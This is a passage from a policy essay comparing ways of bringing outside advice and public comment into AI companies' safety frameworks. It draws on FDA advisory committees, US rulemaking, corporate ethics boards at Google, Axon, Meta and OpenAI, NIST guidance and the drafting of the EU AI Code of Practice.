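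Public Citizen's *Worst Pills, Best Pills* counted 38 meetings across all FDA advisory committees, including those for vaccines and devices, in 2024 and 11 from January to early November 2025. At the first drug meeting in nine months, on 30 April 2026, advisers voted 6–3 against one cancer drug and 7–1 for another (McKenzie, *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a 'narrow restart'*). On 30 September the FDA (2026) began a national search for new scientific members and consumer representatives, so it seems to want to keep the committees.

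Tidmarsh's argument is reasonable for routine cases. A committee adds little when the evidence for a drug is clear, and preparing for a meeting takes months. Meeting less often would do little harm if the FDA still took its hardest decisions to the committees. But officials have the most reason to avoid a meeting when they expect the committee to vote against them. In 2021 the FDA's vaccine committee declined to endorse a third dose of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine for the general population. A few months later the agency authorised the dose without consulting the committee again.

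If a company's executives can choose which changes to its safety framework an advisory board sees, they would be tempted to send it only the easy questions. The company may then have a record of following most of the board's advice only because the questions were easy.

### Balance and openness

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs the FDA's committees and most others that advise the US government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, counted 1,021 committees in the 2023 fiscal year. The act leaves final decisions with federal officials, but it limits how they can set up and run a committee.

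The *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, as published by the General Services Administration, requires a committee's membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented. When an agency creates a committee on its own initiative, it must write a plan explaining how it will find candidates and which perspectives it will include. The agency must consider people who are directly affected as well as those who are qualified. The law also calls for safeguards against improper influence, including by the official who appoints the members.

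The rules distinguish between two kinds of outside member. People appointed for their own judgement count as temporary government employees and must disclose their finances. People appointed to represent a group, such as an industry or a trade union, are expected to argue for it and are not reviewed for conflicts of interest. An AI company could make the same distinction. It might want a virologist with no financial ties to it, but would expect a representative of biology students to take the students' side on which questions its AI blocks.

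Agencies must announce committee meetings in advance, open them to the public with some exceptions, and make detailed minutes and other papers available, according to a GSA brochure. A committee's charter expires after two years unless the agency justifies renewing it or another law sets a different term. This prevents useless committees from continuing indefinitely, but it also lets officials quietly end a committee they find inconvenient by letting its charter expire.

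Openness is easier to enforce than balance, because anyone can see whether a meeting was public. *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* (Perrone, June 2026) reports on the members chosen to consider easing restrictions on several unapproved drugs popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A balanced panel could include people who favour a treatment, but it would also need enough sceptics to test their claims, and the law does not say how many.

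The act does not cover groups that officials assemble to get members' individual advice rather than a collective view. It also does not apply to a private company's own advisory board, so an AI company would have to adopt these rules voluntarily.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee is a closer precedent for revising a safety framework than the FDA's committees, which mostly judge products. It advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, on safety rules for a new technology.

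In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that a modified bacterium could escape a laboratory and spread disease, and in 1974 a group of leading researchers called for a pause in certain experiments. NIH set up the committee that year and issued its first guidelines in 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned others to one of four levels of physical containment, with stricter precautions where the suspected danger was greater. Anthropic's original safety levels had a similar structure.

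At first, nearly all the committee's members were scientists, many in fields that the rules would affect, and critics objected that researchers were regulating themselves. In 1978 the health secretary, Joseph Califano, enlarged the committee to 25 members. About a third came from outside the laboratory sciences, with backgrounds such as law, ethics and public health, and some were known critics of the research.

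For a major change to the guidelines, NIH published the proposal for comment. The committee then debated it in an open meeting and voted, and the NIH director made the decision and published it. Outsiders could therefore see each proposal before it took effect and compare the committee's advice with the outcome.

NIH relaxed the rules in stages. The revision that took effect in January 1979 exempted several classes of experiment and lowered the containment required for many others. NIH made further changes as researchers found that the weakened strain of bacteria they used survived poorly outside the laboratory, and as the feared accidents did not happen. By the early 1980s, most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt.

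In 1981 two of the committee's members, the biologists David Baltimore and Allan Campbell, proposed making the guidelines voluntary. After NIH published the proposal for comment, the committee voted in early 1982 to keep them compulsory for work at institutions that received NIH money, but to loosen many of the details.

The committee's contribution to the good outcome is hard to judge. The original fears may have been exaggerated, in which case almost any process would have ended without a disaster. Scientists kept their majority, so the public members could question a change but not block it alone. NIH also wanted the research to succeed, although it had no product to sell and no rivals trying to release one first.

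The committee nevertheless shows that frequent revision is compatible with public advice. NIH changed its guidelines repeatedly in a fast-moving field, and it usually loosened them. AI companies have the weakest case for acting without notice when they make that kind of change. NIH had new experimental evidence for loosening its guidelines, whereas Anthropic's main reason for dropping its unconditional promise in 2026 was the behaviour of competitors, which is harder for a scientific committee to assess.

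### Boards at Google and Axon

Technology companies have set up advisory boards of their own, with different powers and very different results.

| Body | Power | How the public learned of its advice |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI council | Advisory | It never gave any |
| Axon's AI Ethics Board | Advisory | Its reports and a resignation statement |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Binding on individual posts, advisory on policy | Its published decisions and Meta's replies |
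| OpenAI's Expert Council | Advisory | A newspaper report, in its best-known case |

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and advise on issues such as facial recognition. Thousands of employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council just over a week after announcing it.

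Google chose the members itself and presented them as a finished list. It may have wanted a range of political views, which would be a reasonable aim for a body advising on contested questions. Open nominations and a public explanation of the balance it wanted might have revealed the objections before anyone accepted a seat, though they would not have satisfied everyone.

The AI Ethics Board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer. It was purely advisory, but Axon followed some of its important advice. According to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones*, the company announced in 2019 that it would not put facial recognition on its body cameras. It also dropped a tool for collecting data from social media after the board objected.

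The board later spent more than a year on a proposal to fit Tasers to drones. It considered a limited trial in which police would use a drone only where it might keep them from having to fire a gun. In May 2022 members voted 8–4 against the trial. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also set out the controls a responsible trial would need.

A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much more ambitious plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, alongside cameras streaming live video. The board had never assessed this use and had warned the company for years against constant real-time surveillance. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine of the 12 members wrote that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

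MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reported that Axon stopped its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, had argued that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety. He may be right, but he could have asked the board about the drone before announcing it as a company goal.

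The resignations seem to have achieved more than the vote, although Axon also faced wider public criticism. But members can resign only once, and afterwards they can no longer see the company's plans. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave its Oversight Board more formal power than Google or Axon gave their advisory boards. The Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta must carry out its rulings. It also makes non-binding recommendations about the company's rules. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta can request a policy advisory opinion while it is developing a policy. These opinions are the part of the Board's work most like consulting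 on a safety framework.

One such opinion examined cross-check, a programme that gave extra review to posts by powerful users. Another concerned Meta's policy of removing misinformation about COVID-19. The Board advised Meta to keep the policy while the World Health Organization still considered the disease an international emergency. Because the emergency's status was public, outsiders could tell when the advice would no longer apply. Meta told The Verge that it would continue to consult experts, which did not commit it to a particular policy.

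Meta had responded to 326 recommendations from the Oversight Board by the end of 2025, according to the company's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). The Board's five-year report said Meta had implemented 75 per cent of its recommendations, according to a blog post, *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). This percentage counts a minor change to a notification the same as a new rule about political speech, so it is a poor measure of how much the Board has changed Meta's policies.

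Some individual results are more useful because Meta and the Board tried to measure what happened after the advice. Meta made its notices to users more specific when it removed posts after government requests under local law. Over a year, the share of users it notified rose by 9 per cent on Facebook and 16 per cent on Instagram. After a 2022 ruling on Iranian protests, Instagram posts containing a slogan against the country's supreme leader rose by 29 per cent, though events in Iran could also have affected that number.

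The Board had much less influence on Meta's largest recent change. In January 2025, Meta cut back fact-checking and loosened its rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said the old approach had led to too many mistakes and too much censorship. The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reports that the company gave no examples or error rates. The Board responded in April with 17 recommendations. GigaLaw's *Oversight Board Criticizes Meta for Limits on Fact-Checking* notes that the Board urged Meta to assess the possible harm from the changes.

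Meta later asked the Board for a policy advisory opinion on extending Community Notes to other countries. Community Notes lets users add context to posts, and Meta had already decided to move from fact-checking to this system. The consultation was useful but addressed a narrower question, since the Board could advise only on what to consider when expanding the system abroad.

Meta's Oversight Board operates independently, though Meta funds it. Its public criticism in 2025 suggests that it is still free to criticize the company. But this independence did not help when Meta made a major decision without consulting its members first.

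### OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI

OpenAI announced its expert council on well-being in October 2025, after informally consulting many of the same experts on matters such as parental controls. Digital Watch's *OpenAI forms Expert Council to guide well-being in AI* lists eight members from fields including psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction. They advise on products, research and policy, while OpenAI "remains accountable for the choices we make", according to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*.

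The council has contributed to at least one safeguard. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a "trusted contact" feature for adult users and credited close work with its experts. OpenAI doesn't specify what the members suggested or whether it would have built the feature without them.

The council's best-known advice was about an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT hold erotic conversations. Sam Altman had announced the idea in October 2025. The council's members unanimously opposed it when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the restrictions.

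The company's own figures supported the second concern. Its age-detection system misclassified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of its roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 could have gained access.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode indefinitely but said it was still coming. The council may have contributed to the delay, but the errors in age detection were reason enough on their own. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes a plan to limit adult mode to text, which may also have been a concession to critics or the plan all along.

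The public learned of the unanimous objection from a newspaper, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the council's view or a reply to it. Keeping the council's advice private may let members say things they would not say in front of reporters. But it also lets OpenAI mention its experts when it announces a safeguard and stay silent when they oppose a product.

The council's expertise would not cover most of the dangers in the Preparedness Framework, so OpenAI would need a different group to advise on the framework's thresholds.

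### Why companies followed some advice

Timing seems to matter most, because executives who have publicly defended a decision find it harder to reverse. Axon accepted the advice against facial recognition before it had promised the feature to anyone. But Altman had already announced adult mode when the council heard about it, and Meta had already overhauled its rules when the Board criticised them.

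Making advice public also helps, because outsiders can then see when an organisation rejects it. FDA advisers vote by name, and Meta's Oversight Board publishes its recommendations. Members of Axon's ethics board had begun writing a public report on the limited drone trial when the company announced its broader plan. Requiring a reply helps further, because a company that has to explain a refusal must at least find a reason it can defend.

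How much Meta would have to give up to follow the advice may explain as much as any of this. Meta could easily improve its notifications, whereas restoring fact-checking would have meant abandoning a policy its chief executive had personally announced. A board that mostly recommends easy improvements will look influential even if the company never gives up anything important to follow its advice.

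This comparison is weak evidence for any particular design. It covers only four company boards, which became well known partly because of their disputes. A board that quietly persuaded executives to drop bad ideas would leave little public record. Axon's board had the same advisory role in 2019, when the company listened to it, as in 2022, when the company did not. Meta's Board had much the same powers before and after the 2025 overhaul. Formal design cannot explain those differences, so the subject of the advice and the chief executive's attitude probably mattered too.

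The FDA's record is larger and more systematic, but the agency must follow public laws and courts can review its decisions. An AI company could copy the FDA's procedures without the same reasons to take the results seriously.

A company that wanted to try a standing committee could start by having it review changes to the company's safety framework. Secrecy is a smaller obstacle there than in a risk assessment, because the company will publish most of the framework anyway. The company could commit to sending the committee every proposal to loosen a threshold, including the difficult ones. The committee would vote before the company's board did and publish how each member voted. If the board went ahead despite a negative vote, the company would have to explain why in the framework's changelog.

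## Public comment on published drafts

An organisation that publishes a draft and asks for comments can hear from anyone, including critics it would never have appointed to an advisory board. American federal agencies have had to do this for most new regulations since Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946. Researchers have studied this procedure, known as notice and comment, for decades, with mixed findings. Agencies often change their drafts after reading comments, but they respond more to businesses and other organisations that send technical detail than to large numbers of ordinary people.

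### How notice and comment works

1. The agency publishes its proposed text, with its reasoning and the law that allows it to act.
2. It discloses the main studies and data it relied on, so that critics can check them.
3. Anyone may send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days.
4. The agency answers the significant comments.
5. It publishes the final rule and explains its decision.
6. People whom the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down.

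Congress only outlined this process. In the 1970s, federal courts began to read the agencies' duties more strictly, as Yackee explains in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019). The courts required agencies to give enough notice for people to comment usefully and to explain their final decisions fully.

When an agency proposes a limit on a pollutant, a chemist might point out that the main study used a faulty instrument. The agency may keep the limit, but it must explain why the fault doesn't matter. If it ignores the point, a court may send the rule back. The agency has much less to answer when someone writes only that the limit is too strict.

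The agency must reply to comments but is free to reject all of them. In Yackee's summary, the public has a right to take part but no right to influence the result. In Arnstein's terms this is still consultation, but the duty to reply gives commenters some leverage, because an agency that cannot answer a good objection may lose in court.

An agency's final rule can differ from the draft, but only in ways that commenters could have anticipated. To adopt something quite different, the agency has to publish a new draft. This stops it from inviting comment on a mild proposal and then adopting a harsh one.

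### When agencies skip the draft

An agency may skip publishing a draft for comment if it has "good cause", meaning that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. They can be impracticable under a statutory deadline, unnecessary for a technical correction, and contrary to the public interest in an emergency, when the delay could harm the public.

In *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, measured how often this happens in a random sample of 1,338 final rules from 2003 to 2010. Major rules have large economic effects, such as $100 million or more a year.

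| | Major rules | Other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Published in 2003–2010 | 568 | About 30,000 |
| Share with no published draft | About 35% | About 44% |
| Share of those for which the agency cited good cause | 77% | 61% |

Congress is part of the reason federal agencies issue some major rules without first publishing a draft. GAO examined 123 such rules. For 84 of them, the agency cited a law that required or allowed it to skip the draft, specified what the rule should contain, or set a deadline that the agency thought left too little time for one.

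Agencies often ask for comments after such a rule comes out. They did so for 77 of the 123 rules, but they had no duty to answer, and for 26 of the 77 they neither replied nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26 defined a "pre-existing condition" under the Affordable Care Act. The agency received 4,627 comments on it and had published no response by the time of GAO's report. Late comments are still worth having, because GAO found that agencies often improved the rule when they did reply.

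The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Access Denied* (2025), a fact sheet by an advocacy group, reports that six science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules in the first six months of the second Trump administration and skipped public comment for 182 of them. That is about 30 per cent, a smaller share than GAO found under Presidents Bush and Obama, though GAO covered many more agencies. The group treats the omissions as an attack on public participation, but the share alone doesn't show that the administration did anything unusual. It would be more useful to know how many of the 182 rules were routine corrections and how many removed protections that people would have wanted to defend.

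### How researchers measure influence

Scholars disagree about whether public comment affects decisions. *Deliberative Rulemaking* (Wagner, West and colleagues, 2021) describes one camp that sees it as largely for show, with the decision already made, and another that thinks comments do inform the rules, even though many people are left out.

To test whether comments influence a rule, researchers usually record what each commenter requested and how the rule changed between the draft and the final text, then check whether the two match. In an invented example, a regulator proposes that AI developers report safety incidents within 15 days and publish a yearly summary, and it receives three comments.

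| Feature | Change from draft to final rule | A developer asked for | A letter-writing campaign asked for | A security researcher asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Fewer | Fewer | More | No request |
| Time to report | Longer | Longer | Shorter | No request |
| Public summaries | More frequent | Less frequent | More frequent | More frequent |
| Requests that match | | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 |

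The developer seems to have had more influence than the campaign, but the regulator may have decided to exempt small companies before reading either comment. The security researcher has a perfect score but made only one request, which may have been trivial. If the developer had persuaded officials to weaken the draft before they published it, the table would not show that influence.

Researchers can reduce these problems by comparing many rules and accounting for differences between commenters, such as the length of their comments. They still cannot observe what the agency would have done without the comments, and studies of the FDA's committees have the same problem.

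Computers have made larger studies possible. In *Participatory Inequality*, Dagonel, Judge-Lord and colleagues (2024) assembled more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 American banking reform, and identified lobbying by over 6,000 organisations. *Policy Influence* groups commenters into coalitions that want the same thing and manually checks whether each coalition got it, so that a hundred allied letters don't count as a hundred separate successes or failures.

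### Business influence

Yackee and Yackee (2006) applied this method to about 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Only business commenters influenced the content of final rules, and they had more influence when they made up a larger share of the commenters.

This could mean that agencies favour business, or that businesses send more useful comments. A company that has to follow a rule knows what it would cost and where it would fail, and can pay people to write this down. Officials with technical training tend to find such comments more useful than moral or personal ones. In Yackee's later study of 36 transport rules, businesses took part often and seemed to affect some rules, but did not dominate. State and local governments also commented, which may have given officials another source of detailed information.

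Newer research on financial rules is consistent with the 2006 study. *Comments That Count* (2026) used language models to help analyse letters about corporate governance rules sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Listed companies mostly took management's side, and the ones that wrote often had weaker governance themselves, so they had more to lose from stricter rules. The SEC was more likely to cite these companies' letters in its final rules and to make material changes that they wanted.

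Lobbyists can also try to influence rules outside the comment period. Yackee found signs that private conversations before a draft appears can put ideas on an agency's agenda or keep them off it. After the comment period, a White House office reviews the most significant rules before they become final. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied the office, but not when only public interest groups had.

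An AI company that published a draft safety framework would probably see a similar pattern. Its large customers, investors and rivals would all have the resources to send detailed comments, and some of them would have had the chance to speak to its executives before the draft came out. The biology students whose questions its classifiers block would probably not know the comment period had opened.

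The kind of change a commenter asks for also affects the chance of getting it. *When Will They Listen?*, which examined rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Anthropic's response to readers of RSP 3.0 fits this pattern, because the company clarified two passages but kept its main decision.

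### Mass campaigns

Advocacy groups often ask their supporters to send an agency the same letter. *Public Pressure* used plagiarism-detection methods to match letters to campaigns, and found that 100 organisations, mostly public interest groups, mobilised over 80 per cent of the public comments it examined. Businesses sponsor such campaigns less often, perhaps because they have better ways to be heard.

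*Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, provides the fullest evidence on whether these campaigns work. It covers 22 rules that the Environmental Protection Agency proposed from 2012 onwards and completed before President Obama left office. The researchers compared the 1,049 campaigns these rules attracted with a sample of 417 comments from companies and other organisations. Two people separately coded how each rule had changed, on points such as who had to comply and by when, and a third settled any remaining disagreements.

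| | Mass campaigns | Comments from organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA mentioned in its replies | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average share of requests that matched the final rule | 26% | 42% |

The EPA acknowledged most campaigns but engaged much more with the organisations. Most letters contained little to engage with, since campaign texts averaged 227 words and mainly expressed support or opposition.

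The difference in the last row is harder to interpret because regulated companies and their allies wrote 81 per cent of the comments from organisations, while environmentalists and others who wanted strict rules sponsored 68 per cent of the campaigns. The EPA may have preferred detailed comments, or it may have found it easier to grant companies extra time than to impose stricter limits. Once Balla and colleagues allowed for these and other differences, the organisations' advantage was no longer statistically significant. They don't claim that either kind of comment caused the changes.

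Campaigns may also succeed by preventing a change. Brookings' *More than spam* found that 57 per cent of the EPA campaigns it analysed supported the agency's position and asked it to finish the rule quickly. If the EPA then kept its draft, it is hard to tell whether the campaign helped it resist pressure from industry.

Officials sometimes cite the share of comments that support a rule when it helps their case. In 2015 the head of the EPA told the Senate that 87.1 per cent of more than a million comments supported a disputed rule on water pollution. About 90 per cent of the comments had come from campaigns, so the figure mostly reflected which side had organised better.

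The Regulatory Review's *Mass Comments’ Opportunity Costs* (2021) argues that 50,000 identical letters usually add nothing beyond what the first one says, because an agency is supposed to weigh reasons, not count votes. This is right for questions of fact, such as whether a classifier can be fooled. The strength of public feeling is relevant to questions of value, but the number of letters is a poor measure of that strength because people who answer a campaign's email are not a representative sample.

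### Fake comments and comments written by AI

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rules that stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites, and received more than 22 million comments. After an investigation, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake (Arbel, 2021).

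Mass submissions affected both sides of the debate over the FCC's net neutrality rules. A campaign funded by the broadband industry produced about 8.5 million comments in favour of repeal. The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality* reported that one college student in California used made-up identities to submit about 7.7 million more in support of the existing rules.

The broadband campaign had hired lead generators, firms that collect people's contact details for marketers. The firms were supposed to persuade people to sign up, but several copied names and addresses they already had. One used details stolen in a data breach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *N.Y. Attorney General* (2021). One firm, Fluent, was responsible for about 4.8 million fraudulent comments. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of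 the fraud, though their campaign had ignored warning signs.

Some of this was easy to detect. Only about 6 per cent of the comments were unique, according to *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* (2021), a draft report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how agencies work. Staff could have grouped the rest by wording and read each version once.

AI-written comments are hard to group by matching their wording, because a language model can make the same argument in many different ways. Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, tested this in 2019 with a model that is primitive by today's standards. He submitted 1,001 computer-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme, more than half of all the comments officials received, and afterwards told the officials what he had done. People who later tried to tell his comments from human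 ones did no better than chance.

But AI could also help people comment who otherwise wouldn't. A laboratory worker could use a chatbot to turn a complaint about questions it refused to answer into a comment that cites the relevant clause and proposes new wording. An agency that rejected everything written with AI would lose such comments. It would do better to judge each argument on its merits and ignore how many times it was submitted, though this works only if nobody treats the comments as a poll.

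### The International Accounting Standards Board

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a private body in London that writes the accounting rules used by listed companies in most countries. Like an AI company, it has no legal duty to follow the American procedure, but it has adopted a similar one.

The board publishes an exposure draft, which is the full text of a proposed standard with the reasons for it. It normally allows at least 120 days for comments and posts the letters it receives online. It then debates the comments in public meetings. The final standard comes with a "basis for conclusions", which explains what the board decided on the main points and why it rejected the alternatives. Members who voted against the standard can publish their reasons. A few years later, the board reviews how a major standard has worked.

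Auditors, national standard-setters and companies that prepare accounts write most of the comment letters on draft accounting standards. Investors write far fewer, although the standards exist mainly to inform them. In US federal rulemaking, too, the people who must follow a rule comment more than those it is meant to protect.

In October 2008, during the banking crisis, European governments pressed the International Accounting Standards Board to let banks reclassify some assets so that they would not have to report further falls in market value as losses. With its trustees' agreement, the board made the change without publishing a draft. The trustees later changed the rules so that the board can shorten a comment period in exceptional cases but cannot skip it.

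In 2020 many shops and other tenants received rent reductions because of the pandemic, and the existing standard would have required them to do complicated calculations for each lease. The board published a draft amendment on 24 April, took comments for two weeks and issued the final version on 28 May. Both changes loosened a standard, so emergencies can sometimes justify loosening as well as tightening, but the second case shows that a rule-maker can still consult when it acts quickly.

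### NIST's draft guidance for AI developers

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US agency that writes technical standards. Most of its AI guidance is voluntary, so NIST has no duty to answer comments on it, but the agency still publishes drafts.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) took about 18 months to write its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide for organisations that build or use AI. NIST asked for information in July 2021, published a concept paper and two full drafts, and released the final version in January 2023. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations.

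A later document, from NIST's AI Safety Institute, is much closer to a company's safety framework. It advises developers on preventing people from misusing their most capable models, for example to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. The institute published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* said that more than 70 experts had commented on the first draft. It listed five main changes, including appendices on biological, chemical and cyber risks, and more guidance for developers of open models, which anyone can download and alter.

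NIST did not link any change to a particular comment in its announcement, so outsiders have to infer the links by comparing the texts. The clearest link appears in the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), where the advocacy group noted that the new text gave more detail on timelines across a model's life, as it had requested earlier. The second draft includes a diagram that assigns each of its seven objectives to stages of a model's development and use. The group's request may well have led to this change, but others could have asked for the same thing.

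The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, asked NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance on them existed. In a footnote to *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), NIST acknowledges that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully given the state of the science, and that in such cases the recommended practices may only help developers make progress. The footnote addresses SIIA's concern without using its label. SIIA also asked for guidance that took into account how open a model is, and NIST made a change of that kind.

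Other requests are harder to trace. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), ITIF asked for a mechanism for reporting incidents after a model's release. The second draft mentions that the public can report misuse to the police, incident databases and companies, which only partly meets the request. A short published table of requests and replies would have made it easier to see how each request was handled.

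Many of the commenters were organisations that regularly comment on drafts. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues mention that they had already commented on two other NIST consultations that year. This experience may have improved their advice, but few biology departments or patient groups could comment that often.

CDT (2025), a civil liberties group, called the second draft of NIST's guidelines on managing misuse risk a marked improvement on the first. Comments on the second draft closed on 15 March 2025, and the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no final version after that. This may be because President Trump revoked the executive order behind the guidance within a week of the second draft's release.

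### Whether AI developers have tried it

No developer of advanced AI appears to have published a draft safety framework, taken public comments for a fixed period and answered them before adopting it. OpenAI came closest with the "beta" of its Preparedness Framework, but it did not publicly describe any feedback it received or explain how that feedback affected the next version.

OpenAI went further with a different policy, its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. In May 2024 it published a first draft and collected public comments through an online form for two weeks. The Model Spec covers matters such as how a chatbot should handle a controversial question, and does not set capability thresholds. Still, OpenAI ran an open comment period without noticeably delaying its products.

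### Objections and possible answers

The most obvious difficulty is that comment periods take time. Anthropic amended its RSP four times in the 134 days after it introduced version 3.0. Consecutive 60-day comment periods for those amendments would alone have taken 240 days, while two-week periods would have taken 56. Anthropic could also have combined the minor changes and asked for comments only on changes that affected a threshold, a safeguard or a promise to wait.

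In a real emergency, a company could follow the American practice of adopting a rule first and taking comments afterwards. GAO found that agencies often left these comments unanswered. To give executives a reason to read them, the company could make the emergency change expire after, say, 90 days unless it had published its replies and voted to keep the new text.

NIST published draft appendices on biological and chemical misuse for anyone to read, so secrecy need not prevent people from commenting on a framework's wording. The evidence behind a threshold is harder to share, but a confidential reviewer could read it and tell commenters whether the company's public summary was fair.

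A company could limit flooding by asking specific questions, grouping similar answers and stating in advance that it will not treat them as votes. Requiring commenters to prove who they are would stop most impersonation, but it would also deter employees of AI companies who know about a problem and fear for their jobs. These employees could give their names to an independent organisation that confirmed they were real and passed on their comments anonymously. The company would probably sort the comments with its own AI, which might miss or misread criticism of the company. If the company published all the comments, critics could sort them again with another model.

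Lobbying by rivals is harder to deal with. A competitor might demand a strict threshold to slow the company down, or a loose one so that it could later adopt the same standard itself. But rivals also understand the technology better than almost anyone, so excluding them would lose good advice. Requiring commenters to declare their financial interests would help readers judge their arguments, but it wouldn't help people who cannot afford to write a detailed comment. California's utilities regulator partly remedies this problem by ordering utilities to pay the costs of consumer groups that make a substantial contribution to its decisions. An AI company could similarly pay independent scientists to help affected parties prepare comments, provided that someone else chose the scientists.

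No court can make a company respond to comments, so it could run a comment period, ignore the best objections and adopt its original draft. A committee of the accounting board's trustees checks that the board has followed its own procedure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could do the same for changes to the RSP, though it currently has no power to send a change back.

California's SB 53 might provide a stronger check, because it holds large developers to the revision process they describe in their frameworks. If a developer's framework promised a comment period and replies to comments, skipping either could expose the developer to penalties. The developer could still remove the promise later, but it would first have to publish the proposed change and answer comments on it.

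## Rules drafted jointly by companies, experts and civil society

In joint drafting, outsiders help shape a text over months of meetings, rather than comment on one that someone else has written. Some of them may also be able to block it. Their influence depends on who writes the text and who can reject it.

| Process | Who writes the text | Who can block it | Who makes the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
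| EU Code of Practice for AI models | Independent experts | No participant, though companies could refuse to sign | The European Commission and EU member states |
| European technical standards | Working groups of experts, many from companies | National standards bodies, by voting | The Commission, on whether a standard counts under EU law |
| US negotiated rulemaking | A committee that includes the agency | Usually any member | The agency, after public comment |

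The EU Code is the closest precedent for a safety framework because it covers many of the same risks and companies, though the other two have existed longer.

### How the EU wrote its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning harms on a very large scale. The Act left the details of how to do this to a voluntary code due by 2 May 2025. Following the code gives companies a simple way to show that they comply with the Act.

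The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. It received almost 430 submissions to an opening consultation in 2024, and nearly 1,000 participants joined the first online plenary on 30 September. According to the Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the participants included model providers, businesses that build on their models, industry bodies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics.

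The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead four working groups and write the Code. The experts included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Marietje Schaake, a former Member of the European Parliament. One group covered transparency and copyright, and the other three covered the assessment of systemic risks, technical safeguards, and governance inside companies.

| Text | Published | Written comments due | Time to comment |
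|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 days |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 days, over Christmas |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 days |
| Final Code | 10 July 2025 | None | None |

After each draft, participants could speak or answer polls in working group meetings and send written comments. The chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft, according to the European Commission, and published the second draft three weeks after the deadline. They acknowledged that, because they had so little time, they had mostly clarified the text and added detail. By the end, participants had sent more than 1,600 responses, according to a closing message reproduced by CEPIC, a picture industry association.

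Most participants therefore commented on drafts rather than writing them. The process was closer to three short comment periods with meetings in between, and the chairs decided what to write. This had advantages over ordinary notice and comment, since participants could see how the text was developing and object again if the chairs ignored them in the next draft. But the chairs do not appear to have published a reply to each significant comment, which an American agency would have had to do.

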